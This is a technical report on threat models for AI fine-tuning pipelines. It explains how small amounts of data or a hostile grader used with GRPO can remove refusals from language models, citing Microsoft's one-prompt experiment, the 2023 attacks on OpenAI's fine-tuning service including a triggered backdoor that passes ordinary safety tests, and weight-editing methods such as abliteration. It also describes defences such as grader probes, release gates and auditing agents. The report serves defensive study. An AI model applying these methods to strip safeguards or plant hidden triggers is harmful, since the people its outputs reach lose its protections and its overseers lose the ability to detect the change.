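# Threat modelling for AI pipelines that accept fine-tuning data or adapt models downstream

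## How fine-tuning pipelines work and what a threat model of one contains

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Organisations use it to give a general model the tone, formats and specialist knowledge their work needs, at fairly low cost. The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning. The new training examples may come from customers, suppliers, the product's users or other software.

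All of these contributors can influence the model. A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who could damage it, where they could act, what they would gain and what would stop them. In fine-tuning, the main thing at risk is the model's safety behaviour, meaning how it has learned to respond to harmful requests, chiefly by refusing them. Very little data may be enough to undo this behaviour. In a Microsoft experiment, one training prompt removed the refusals of fifteen models. The threat model therefore has to cover people who contribute only a handful of records.

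### One job, from intake to serving

Suppose a software firm wants a model that answers support questions in its house style. The first stage is intake, the collection of examples. Staff might export old support conversations, pay a contractor to write better ones and download a public dataset to fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who use the company's hosted service, gives a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, in which case each example is 2% of the training data. Some services let the firm skip the export. *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how customers of Bedrock, a model-hosting service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can train directly on stored logs of earlier use. The training set then includes requests typed by anyone who used the product while the logs were being collected.

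Filtering comes next. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, software checks the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) points out that filtering for harmful content leaves a gap, because data with nothing overtly harmful in it can still shift a model away from its safety behaviour.

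The provider's machines then go through the examples and adjust the model's weights, the very many numbers that determine its output. What comes out faces a release gate, meaning the tests a fine-tuned model must pass before it serves anyone. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate; customers cannot alter the threshold. OpenAI tests thirteen categories of content, each with a threshold of its own. (OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates: organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody can start a new job from 6 January 2027, although existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.)

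Finally, the firm deploys the model to its customers, perhaps with a moderation filter that screens its answers. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) identifies the same three places to check (the dataset, the tuned model and the live answers) and explains how an attacker may evade the first two checks. The dataset can look innocuous, and the tuned model can behave well in every test until a trigger known only to the attacker appears. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor. The live conversations are also logged, and if the firm uses the log as data for its next fine-tuning job, the deployed model's conversations feed back into training.

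### How training changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the given answer and slightly adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Whoever writes the answers therefore decides quite directly what the model learns.

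Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A contributor may only choose between answers without writing any, but swapping the labels on a pair trains the model to favour the worse answer.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on its own answers. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes it, the system samples several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. The training file may hold only prompts, in which case whoever wrote the grader has most of the influence. The method can only strengthen something the model already produces occasionally, and OpenAI warns customers that it won't work if the model's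 success rate is zero.

Any of these methods can either change all of a model's weights or leave them unchanged and put the result in an adapter, a small set of added weights that loads on top of the base model. LoRA is the best-known adapter technique. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes open sharing of them as commonplace. An organisation may therefore load an adapter without knowing anything about how it was trained. However, an organisation that keeps the adapter as a separate file can remove it to restore the base model.

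### How safety behaviour gets in, and how testers measure it

Developers use these same methods to train safety behaviour into a model. After pretraining, in which it learns to predict large quantities of text, a model refuses harmful requests only inconsistently. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI published its data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes post-training on supervised examples, then preference pairs, then reinforcement. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked how often the smaller version gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% before post-training. In the branch built for ordinary chat, it fell to 3.0% after the supervised stage, rose during preference training, and ended at 3.9%. The developer's own later training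 had therefore raised the rate slightly, without any ill intent.

The safety data is simple in form. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer to a harmful request, and another 10,000 built on harmless requests. In one version of the harmless pairs, a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. The harmless pairs matter because a model can easily learn to refuse too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes adding short harmless requests, such as "Write..." and "Explain...", for much the same reason, since nearly every short task in the safety data would otherwise have had a refusal as its answer. The model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline, and later training can push that boundary in either direction.

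Safety examples may also be a small share of the supervised training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists about 2.1 million supervised examples, of which 10,957, or roughly half a percent, come from a safety dataset called CoCoNot. Repeating the safety training after each customer's job would cost too much because the data is typically large, according to an earlier survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

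The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If a judge J returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then over n requests

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(answer, request).

The formula doesn't specify which requests to use, what counts as harmful, how to judge the answers, or how many tries each request gets. The number of tries alone can outweigh everything else. A model that answers each harmful request harmfully one time in ten scores 10% if testers ask once, and about 65% if they ask ten times and count any harmful answer as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail on such points. They require that the two rates estimate comparable quantities and that each rate validly measure its own quantity. They also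 note growing doubt about treating refusal as the whole of safety. Their analysis covers prompting attacks, not fine-tuning, but the caution seems to apply to both. Rates measured before and after one fine-tuning job, with the same requests, judge and settings, are good evidence about that job, but rates from different papers are much weaker evidence about which attack is worse.

### Why one example can change unrelated answers

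A model does not keep a separate compartment for each subject. The same weights serve every request, so an update that improves the answer to one training example also alters, by a little or a lot, the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how this influence builds up step by step, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the analysis to refusals. For one small training step on a prompt x with answer y, the change in the model's prediction for some other prompt x′ is approximately

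Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

π is the probability the model gives each possible next token, and η is the step size. G is the gap between what the model predicted for the training example and what the example contains, so a more surprising example produces a larger update. K measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts, and A adjusts for what the model currently predicts at x′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the effect more simply as depending on how similar the two examples are and how strong the updating force is.

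The similarity in K is similarity inside the network, which need not match what a reader would call the same topic. Fraud and weapons are different subjects, for example, but a safety-trained model refuses requests about both. There is some reason to think these refusals share a mechanism. Li and colleagues cite work that found a single direction in a model's internal activity that mediates refusal, and removing it stopped the model refusing altogether. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* concentrates on the first token of the answer because the rest depends heavily on it, so a small shift there can turn a refusal into compliance. These findings don't predict how far a particular job will move a particular model, because the approximation holds for one small step and a job consists of many. An organisation has to test to find out.

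### The parts of a threat model

A threat model first lists what the organisation wants to protect, including the model's safety behaviour. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways this behaviour can fail, depending on whether the failure needs a trigger. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Safety alignment drift, as they call it, is a general change in the model's behaviour that needs no trigger, and it includes refusing too much as well as too little. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding drift but a poor chance of finding a backdoor. An organisation will probably also list the quality of the model's work and the confidentiality of its training data.

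Next come the people who can act, and it helps to keep five actors apart.

A hostile customer uploads data to a hosted fine-tuning service to get a model that no longer refuses. Huang and colleagues add that the customer could also want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers. The provider can defend against this customer with the release gate and by closing the account.

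An outside data supplier never handles the model, but the dataset it sells or publishes may contain poisoned records, which are training examples planted to change the behaviour of any model trained on them. Li and colleagues observe that organisations often rely on crowdsourced or community data that they find hard to vet. The main defences are provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it, and filtering data at intake.

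An ordinary user, who can only type requests and rate answers, has no influence over training unless the organisation trains on its logs or ratings. If it does, limiting how much any one account can contribute becomes a security control.

An insider, such as an employee or contractor, has legitimate access to the data, the grader, the code or the weights, and may be able to switch off the checks that restrict everyone else. The natural defences are review by a second person and a log that the insider cannot edit.

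The fifth actor is an automated process, which has no intent but can do the same damage. An example is a script that gathers a model's outputs and trains the next version on them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, describes self-updating models that drift towards unsafe behaviour. Deterrence and identity checks are useless against such processes.

Much of the literature concentrates on hostile customers, although Huang and colleagues judge that customers more often upload harmful data by accident than on purpose. This affects which controls are worth funding. Contracts, identity checks and the threat of a ban only work on people with a motive and something to lose. Testing the finished model works the same way whether the harm came from malice or a careless data export.

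### Training access and reach

Where an actor can act depends on training access, meaning which parts of the training a party controls. There are four levels.

| Level | What the party decides | What the provider can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which prompts and answers go into training | The data, the tuned model and its live answers |
| Grader | Which of the model's own answers earn a high score | The prompts, the grader, the tuned model and its live answers |
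| Training code | How examples or scores turn into changes to the weights | Whatever passes through the provider's machines, including the tuned model if it stays there |
| Weights | The numbers themselves, and where the model runs | Nothing, once the party holds its own copy |

The grader should have its own level because a filter on the training file cannot check it. AWS customers can already supply their own grader, as *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains. Li and colleagues instead divide attackers into those who tamper with data, edit weights, distribute adapters or work through a hosted interface. Their list does not include the grader.

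Access also determines which defences are available. Huang and colleagues state that the defences they survey assume the provider carries out the defence and has full control of safety training, fine-tuning and deployment. This assumption fits when the customer only uploads data, fits poorly when the customer writes the training code, and fails when the customer downloads the weights. The defender's access matters too. Li and colleagues note that a defender who can see only a model's text output will usually detect less than one who can inspect its weights.

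A threat model needs to include each actor's reach, the set of people served by the model that a given training run changes, because an actor's access does not determine how many people the actor can hurt. On Bedrock, AWS keeps each custom model private to the customer who made it and does not use it to improve the models it offers to the public. A customer who spoils such a model affects only themselves and anyone they serve with it. If a firm instead trains one support assistant on all its users' conversations and deploys it to all of them, an ordinary user has the weakest access of any actor, a few typed messages among many thousands, but a reach that covers every other user.

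## Microsoft's experiment: one training prompt removes refusals from fifteen models

The best-known evidence that a tiny amount of training data can remove a model's refusals comes from Microsoft. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of each of fifteen open models on a single request for a fake news article, then tested the copies on many other kinds of harmful requests. In four of the five standard tests, every copy answered at least 76% of the requests harmfully.

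The models had between 7 and 20 billion weights and came from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The experimenters had far more access than an ordinary user of a support assistant. They held the weights, ran the training code, chose the request and wrote the grader, so the experiment shows what a party with full control can do with very little data. Whether people with less control pose a similar risk depends on which part of the set-up removed the refusals.

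### Scores in place of answers

The training prompt asked the model to write a fake news article that could cause panic or chaos. Microsoft calls the prompt relatively mild and notes that it mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The prompt came without an example answer. As usual in reinforcement fine-tuning, the model wrote its own answers and a grader, here a second model, scored them. Answers that carried out the request directly and in detail scored higher than refusals or cautious replies, and the cycle repeated with the same prompt.

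The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement fine-tuning. It ignores how good an answer is in absolute terms and compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes that kind of answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request and a grader that favours compliance gives these invented scores:

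| Answers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six refusals | 0 each | −0.5 each |
| One hedged, partial answer | 2 | +0.5 |
| One full answer | 6 | +2.5 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The one full answer gets by far the largest push, although six of the eight answers were refusals.

Multiplying all eight scores by ten, or adding three to each, would leave the advantages unchanged, because only the order and relative spacing of the scores matter. A grader whose scores are closer together, giving 0.2 and 0.6 where this one gives 2 and 6, therefore trains the model just as strongly. If the grader instead gave refusals the high scores, the same request would train the model to refuse more reliably. Microsoft notes that developers commonly use GRPO to make models better behaved.

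If all eight answers are refusals and all score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this as an obstacle in safety training, where the signal can vanish on difficult harmful prompts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that earlier safety training limits what later training can find, because GRPO can strengthen only what a model already produces.

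This may explain why a mild request was enough. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B already answered two of the ten fake news requests in the Sorry-Bench set of harmful requests, but none of those about malware or terrorism. If a model sometimes answers a request, the grader has some answers to reward. This is a problem for defenders because intake filters screen for severe content. For example, a request for an alarming news story would probably pass Azure's check on uploaded data.

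### What the fifteen models did afterwards

For their headline figures, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate by the share of the original model's general ability that survived, so that a model that answers every request with nonsense doesn't count as a success. The average was 79% with one training prompt and 81% with the full training set, which was drawn from the AdvBench collection of harmful requests.

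They compared this with two earlier methods that edit a model's weights directly. Abliteration, which removes the refusal direction described in the previous section, averaged 69%. TwinBreak, which deletes weights that seem to matter for safety, averaged 58%, although its public code worked on only ten of the fifteen models.

Although one-prompt training scored higher on average than abliteration, the experiment doesn't establish that GRPO removes refusals more thoroughly than a competent abliteration does. Russinovich and colleagues used abliterated copies that other people had published, and the copies of the four Ministral models had lost much of their ability. One fell from 85% to 2% on school maths problems. Recalculating the averages from the published results without those four models gives about 80% for both methods.

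The important difference for a threat model is the access each method needs. Abliteration and TwinBreak require the model's weights, while GRPO requires prompts and a grader, both of which a hosted training service may let its customers supply. The ranking hardly matters, because anyone who holds the weights could already remove the model's refusals.

GPT-OSS-20B shows how widely the change spread. Its attack success rate on Sorry-Bench rose from 13% to 93%. The original model had given no harmful answers at all in 25 of the 44 categories, and after training on the one request it answered at least 60% of the requests in every category. (With about ten requests per category, the individual figures are rough.)

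Results on other tests were less uniform. On StrongREJECT, which scores how fully an answer complies, the same model rose from nearly zero to only 46%, and the one-prompt results for all fifteen models ranged from 46% to 72%, so some answers that counted as harmful on other tests were probably not very useful to the person asking. Three of the fifteen models already answered roughly 70% or more of Sorry-Bench before this training, so they had few refusals to remove.

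On three of the models, Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the training set until one prompt remained, retraining the model each time, and the combined score stayed high throughout. Using a different collection of harmful requests also made little difference.

Microsoft says the models lost their safety without becoming less useful, which is about right on average, but most got worse at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests this skill with instructions such as a required format, thirteen of the fifteen models scored lower after one-prompt training, and seven lost ten points or more. A DeepSeek model fell furthest, from 59% to 25%. GPT-OSS-20B lost about thirteen points, but gains on four of the five other tests cancelled out the loss in its average. An organisation that compares individual capability scores before and after a fine-tuning job might therefore notice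 something odd, but it shouldn't rely on this, since two models improved on IFEval and a few others barely changed.

A direct safety test is much better at detecting this change. The change needed no trigger, and it was so large that a few dozen ordinary harmful requests would have revealed it in nearly all of these models. Microsoft therefore advises teams that adapt models to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability benchmarks. This works for an organisation that wants to know what its own training did, but it doesn't stop a hostile party who holds the weights, since they can skip the test.

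### What changed inside the models

Russinovich and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence, each from a different model, about how one request could affect so many subjects.

In the first test, the researchers asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after the one-prompt training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The trained model rated 93% of the requests lower than the original had, and 3% higher. The researchers took this as a sign that training had shifted the model's general notion of harmfulness as well as suppressing its habit of refusing.

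That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A rating is itself an answer, and training that makes a model more willing to comply might also make it less willing to call a request harmful, even if it still recognizes the harm internally. A later paper, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. At the end of the user's request, a probe built on the original model still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the model's answer, the separation was slightly weaker, especially in versions that had lost more of their refusals. Those models had gone through supervised training on harmless data, so the finding doesn't contradict Microsoft's,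 but it suggests that a model can stop refusing and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The second test looked at refusal directly. Instead of a single refusal direction, Russinovich and colleagues used a small set of directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which they call the refusal subspace. They estimated this subspace for the original Gemma2-9B and again for its one-prompt version. They then intervened on the model's activity while it responded to 42 harmful requests:

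| Intervention | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original subspace | 28.6% |
| Remove the subspace found after training | 61.9% |
| Remove the original and put the later one in its place | 47.6% |

If training had left the subspace where it was, removing either version would have had the same effect. If training had moved it somewhere entirely different, removing the later version should have done very little. The results fall in between, with an average angle of about 29 degrees between the two subspaces, so training appears to have rotated the refusal mechanism without destroying it. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since the test covered only 42 requests and one model. It fits the idea that refusals on different subjects share a mechanism, in which case changing refusals on one subject would change them on the others.

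The results were different for an image model, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with built-in safety training. Russinovich and colleagues trained it on 200 prompts, all for sexual content, and the share of harmful images on new prompts in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The increase on violent and disturbing prompts was smaller and less consistent. They report qualitatively similar effects from training on ten prompts, which is the run Microsoft's public account describes. They did not try training an image model on a single prompt.

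Microsoft's researchers suggest that the effect spread less in image models because those models may have had less harmful knowledge to uncover. A language model learns a great deal about harmful subjects in its original training, and that knowledge becomes available once the refusals are gone. An image model may never have learned to depict some kinds of harmful content well, or its safety training may have partly erased that ability. If this explanation is right, the wide spread in language models depends on what they already know, and a model with real gaps in its knowledge should be harder to make harmful this way.

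### One prompt, but all of the training

The phrase "a single example" describes Microsoft's experiment accurately but is easy to misread. The set-up differed in two ways from what the phrase usually suggests, which is one bad record slipped into a large file.

Everything that pushed the model towards compliance came from the grader. The training request had no answer attached, so the model had nothing in the file to imitate. Someone who could contribute that request but could not influence the grader would have achieved nothing, and if the grader favoured refusals, they would have made the model slightly safer.

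The second is that the request made up all of the training. The model saw it repeatedly, wrote new answers each time, and received new scores. If such a job ran for twenty rounds with eight answers each (invented figures), it would use one prompt and 160 graded answers, all pushing the model in the same direction, with no other data to counteract them.

By contrast, one harmful record in a supervised job with 10,000 records makes up 0.01% of the examples. If the job uses batches of 32 and goes through the file three times, it updates the weights about 940 times. The harmful record contributes to three of those updates, each shared with 31 other records. As the previous section explained, surprising examples affect the weights more than ordinary ones, but even if this record had fifty times the average effect, it would account for only about 0.5% of the total.

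The number of examples and their share of the training signal are separate quantities. Microsoft's experiment used only one prompt, but that prompt supplied the entire training signal, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of one record in 10,000.

A small share of harmful records is not necessarily safe. The other 9,999 records may have nothing to do with refusals, and so dilute the harmful record without counteracting it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless examples designed to move them from refusing to answering. The damage grew as these examples made up more of the data, which supports the emphasis on share, but mixing in ordinary data only partly prevented it. Russinovich and colleagues also cite research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to compromise a model, so for some attacks the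 count may matter more than the share.

The supervised attack with the fewest examples seems to be in *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), which reports removing safety behaviour with ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports the opposite effect, restoring lost refusals with a single safety example. In both papers, these examples were the only training data. There appears to be no published case in which one supervised record in a large, otherwise ordinary dataset removed a model's refusals.

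### Support from other experiments

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the one-prompt result. Microsoft has not released the code, though it offers access on request for legitimate research. Good independent evidence supports the broader claim that reinforcement fine-tuning with a hostile grader removes safety behaviour using very little data.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion four months earlier in *HarmRLVR*. They used GRPO to train five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 64 harmful prompts, again without answers. The average attack success rate afterwards was 96%, counting only answers with the highest harm rating. Llama-3-8B still reached 89% when trained on ten prompts.

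The study also compares supervised and reinforcement training on the same 64 prompts. With supervised training on harmful answers written by an uncensored model, Llama-3-8B reached 84%, against 97% with reinforcement. Both figures are very high, and the gap between them matters less to a defender than the data each method requires. The reinforcement file contains only the 64 questions, without the openly harmful answers that give a filter a fair chance of catching the supervised file.

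Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty, common in reinforcement training, for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. With the penalty in place, attack success on Llama-3-8B was still between 87% and 94%, depending on how they applied it. Microsoft's runs also included a small penalty of this kind. Such penalties appear to protect a model's general ability much better than its refusals, although organisations sometimes treat them as a safety measure.

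Reinforcement fine-tuning does not damage safety by nature. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied Qwen2.5 models trained with graders that check whether a maths answer is right or a program works. Across five safety tests, the models kept their safety behaviour or improved on it. Cho and colleagues also derived a limit on how far safety can drift:

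change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

Here s is the chance that a given line of answer is safe, and w is a weight that grows with that line's chance of earning the reward. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much s and w vary together, and E is an average. Both are taken over the original model's answers. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the average safety of the answers does not change. A maths grader comes close to this because a correct sum is no more or less safe than an incorrect one. Microsoft's grader is at the opposite extreme because only an unsafe answer to a harmful request could earn a high score.

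The result helps in thinking about graders, but it treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. It does not model how training on one prompt can affect thousands of others through shared weights, which is what Russinovich and colleagues observed. A grader that looks neutral on the training prompts could still affect behaviour on other prompts, so the tuned model needs testing even when the grader seems harmless.

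### The grader as a point of attack

Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder for a hosting provider to screen than supervised fine-tuning. The provider can read the prompts, but the customer's grader may run on the customer's own machines, in which case the provider sees only the scores the grader returns.

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test such a grader from outside. While the customer's job is running, the provider adds a few deliberately harmful answers, written by a separate model, to the answers being scored. If the grader gives these a higher average score than the rest, the provider concludes that it rewards harm and reverses the scores for that group, so that training pushes the model away from harmful answers.

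They tested the defence on small models with training jobs in which one prompt in five was harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task, a card game with simple arithmetic. Training without the defence raised the model's harm score from about 7 to 28.6. With the defence, the score after training was 6.8, and the model lost no skill at the card game. The defence was weaker on two other tasks, where harm scores averaged 14.5 and 22.0, compared with roughly 60 without it, and the results varied widely between runs.

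Early on, false alarms reached about 75% of the harmless groups but did little damage. They mostly occurred when the model was failing the task completely and every answer scored zero. Identical scores give the model nothing to learn from, whether or not the provider reverses them. An attacker who knew about the probes and tried to evade them raised the share of missed groups from about 5% to about 30%, but the harm score stayed low. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues leave other evasions to future work, so it is too early to assume the method would stop a determined customer. The method also needs nearly 50% more memory.

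In the same experiments, the harm score rose with the share of harmful prompts in the job. When one in five prompts was harmful, the score differed greatly between models. In one family, the version with 2 billion weights ended at 37 and the version with 8 billion at 11. A hostile grader that acts on a minority of the prompts can therefore do real damage, but much less reliably than one that controls the whole job.

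### A grader that penalises refusals by mistake

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues explicitly allow for customers who do this unintentionally. Nobody appears to have measured it in a real company, so what follows is inferred from how GRPO works.

Suppose a software firm trains its support assistant on prompts from its own logs. The firm's grader gives 1 point if the answer resolves the customer's question and 0 if it does not, so "I can't help with that" scores 0. This is sensible for nearly all support questions, since an assistant that refuses to explain an invoice has failed.

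But the logs will probably contain a few requests that the assistant ought to refuse, such as how to get into a colleague's account. If the model writes eight answers to one of these, and seven refuse (scoring 0) while one complies (scoring 1), the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The compliant answer receives an advantage of about +2.6, and each refusal about −0.4. On an ordinary question where half of the eight answers succeed, each good answer receives only +1. The formula gives rarer successes a larger advantage, so training reinforces the one unsafe answer more strongly than any of the good answers to the ordinary question.

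A grader can penalize refusals even if its criteria don't mention them. One that rewards thoroughness or predicts customer satisfaction would tend to give refusals lower scores because they are short and disappointing. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so even a slight bias becomes a full-strength training signal when the answers are otherwise equally good.

It is hard to say how much harm this would do. Requests of this kind might make up one prompt in a thousand, far below the one in five that Huang, Balashankar and colleagues tested. When the model refuses all eight times, the prompt has no effect on it. The damage from a single job could well be negligible. It would be more worrying if the firm retrained every month on fresh logs, because each round would start from a model slightly more willing to comply, so groups with no compliant answer would become rarer.

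The check takes little work. Before training, the firm can take some requests that its assistant should refuse, write one refusal and one compliant answer to each, and score both with the grader. If the compliant answer scores higher, the firm needs to add a rule for such requests to the grader or remove them from the training set. The provider's probe works the same way, except that when a firm tests its own grader, nobody is trying to evade the test.

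### Which pipelines the result describes

The one-prompt result applies most directly to anyone who controls both the prompts and the grader, such as people who hold a model's weights and customers of services that let them write the training loop. It plausibly extends to hosted services that run the training but accept a customer's grader, because the customer still supplies the prompts and grader that removed the refusals. Providers of these hosted services can probe the grader and test the finished model before serving it.

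It also applies to an insider who can edit the grader. This person does not need to touch the data, so a provenance system that records every training example would show nothing unusual. The grader needs its own version history and a second reviewer for changes, like the organisation's other important code.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the threat from an outside supplier who contributes some records to a large supervised dataset, or from a user whose conversations end up among thousands of others. These people don't control the grader or how much of the training uses their data. They may still be dangerous, but the evidence for that has to come from other experiments.

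The fifteen models were also fairly small, and their weights were public. It is unknown whether one prompt would also remove refusals from the much larger models that companies offer only through hosted services. Customers of those services usually start with the lowest level of access, uploading a file of prompts and answers for the provider to inspect.

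## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: customers who upload their own data

OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service is the best-documented case in which the customer controls only the training data. The customer uploads a file of prompts and answers, OpenAI trains one of its models on the file, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet without receiving the weights.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a customer needed very little data to make a model answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the training data. They then tested the model on 330 requests covering eleven kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harm. The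 share of answers with the highest harm rating rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after it. With a hundred examples, the share was 91.8%.

The harmful examples made up all of the training data, as in Microsoft's one-prompt experiment, so the result applies to a hostile customer, not to a supplier whose records are mixed in with thousands of others. That customer may be the only user of the tuned model, in which case the harm comes from what they do with its answers.

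### Why the first checks failed

OpenAI already screened uploaded files in 2023, but its screen flagged none of the hundred harmful examples, partly because the filter was lenient. When Qi and colleagues ran the harmful answers through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged 21%, and two other common filters flagged 17% and 27%. GPT-4, instructed to apply the usage policy, gave all one hundred examples the highest harm rating, so a provider could have caught this file by paying for a better filter.

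The second file also held ten examples. None was overtly harmful, so a better filter would not have caught them. The file passed every screen tried, including GPT-4, and training on it raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

Qi and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training data, which a provider can do for every job without the customer's help. Mixing 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones cut the harmful rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Mixing ten into the second file cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. Unlike the unrelated records discussed in the previous section, safety examples counteract the harmful ones as well as diluting them. Both models were still much less safe than the original.

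Testing the tuned model doesn't depend on what the file looks like, but a backdoor can defeat the test (see the first section). One of their models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the trigger was present. A provider that relied on the ordinary test would probably have released the model.

(They also found that harmless datasets weakened safety, though by less.)

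### What providers check now

OpenAI added more checks over the following years. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), it promised to run continuous automated safety tests on tuned models and monitor how customers used them. When a model fails the release gate described in the first section, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft gives similar feedback earlier in the process. If a customer's file fails screening, Microsoft names the types of harm it detected and does not charge for the job. This feedback helps honest customers repair their datasets, but it presumably helps hostile customers too.

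OpenAI keeps a usable copy of the model from each of the last three passes through the training data, so a gate needs to test every copy that the customer can use. A customer can also start a new job from a model that an earlier job produced. Small losses of safety could add up over a series of jobs, so the gate also needs to compare each copy with the original base model.

Stricter checks can also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the service rejected clean, policy-compliant data as unsafe. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a tuned model failed the safety tests even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this recurring. These are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI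 can say how common such rejections were, but they suggest that the result of a provider's safety checks can change while the data stays the same. A customer that depends on a tuned model should therefore record when it passed and which base model it used.

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that even an accurate filter cannot be enough to stop fine-tuning attacks if it checks training examples or live answers one at a time. Defences that examine the whole fine-tuning job or the model's internal activity are more promising.

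### An agent that audits the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model to investigate each fine-tuning job before release. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training file and to the model before and after tuning.

The auditor could read individual examples or request a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model produced by reading every example, a hundred at a time. It used these to guess what the training was meant to teach, then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and compared their answers. It could also run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiment, unchanged or adapted to patterns it had found in the data, and write short programs to help. Finally, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its evidence. The provider chooses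 the score that triggers an alarm.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight hostile jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job twenty times with each set of tools. All eight hostile jobs had run on OpenAI's own service and had evaded its existing defences. The detection rates below are for a threshold at which 1% of the audits of harmless jobs raised an alarm:

| What the agent could use | Audits of hostile jobs that raised an alarm |
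|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| The standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summary of the file, and programs | 56.2% |

The second row is close to an ordinary release gate. Most of the hostile models behaved fairly well on the standard test because they showed the harmful behaviour only when prompted in the way the attacker intended. Seeing the training data let the agent work out what to test. A provider that doesn't share results between its data screen and its release gate loses this advantage.

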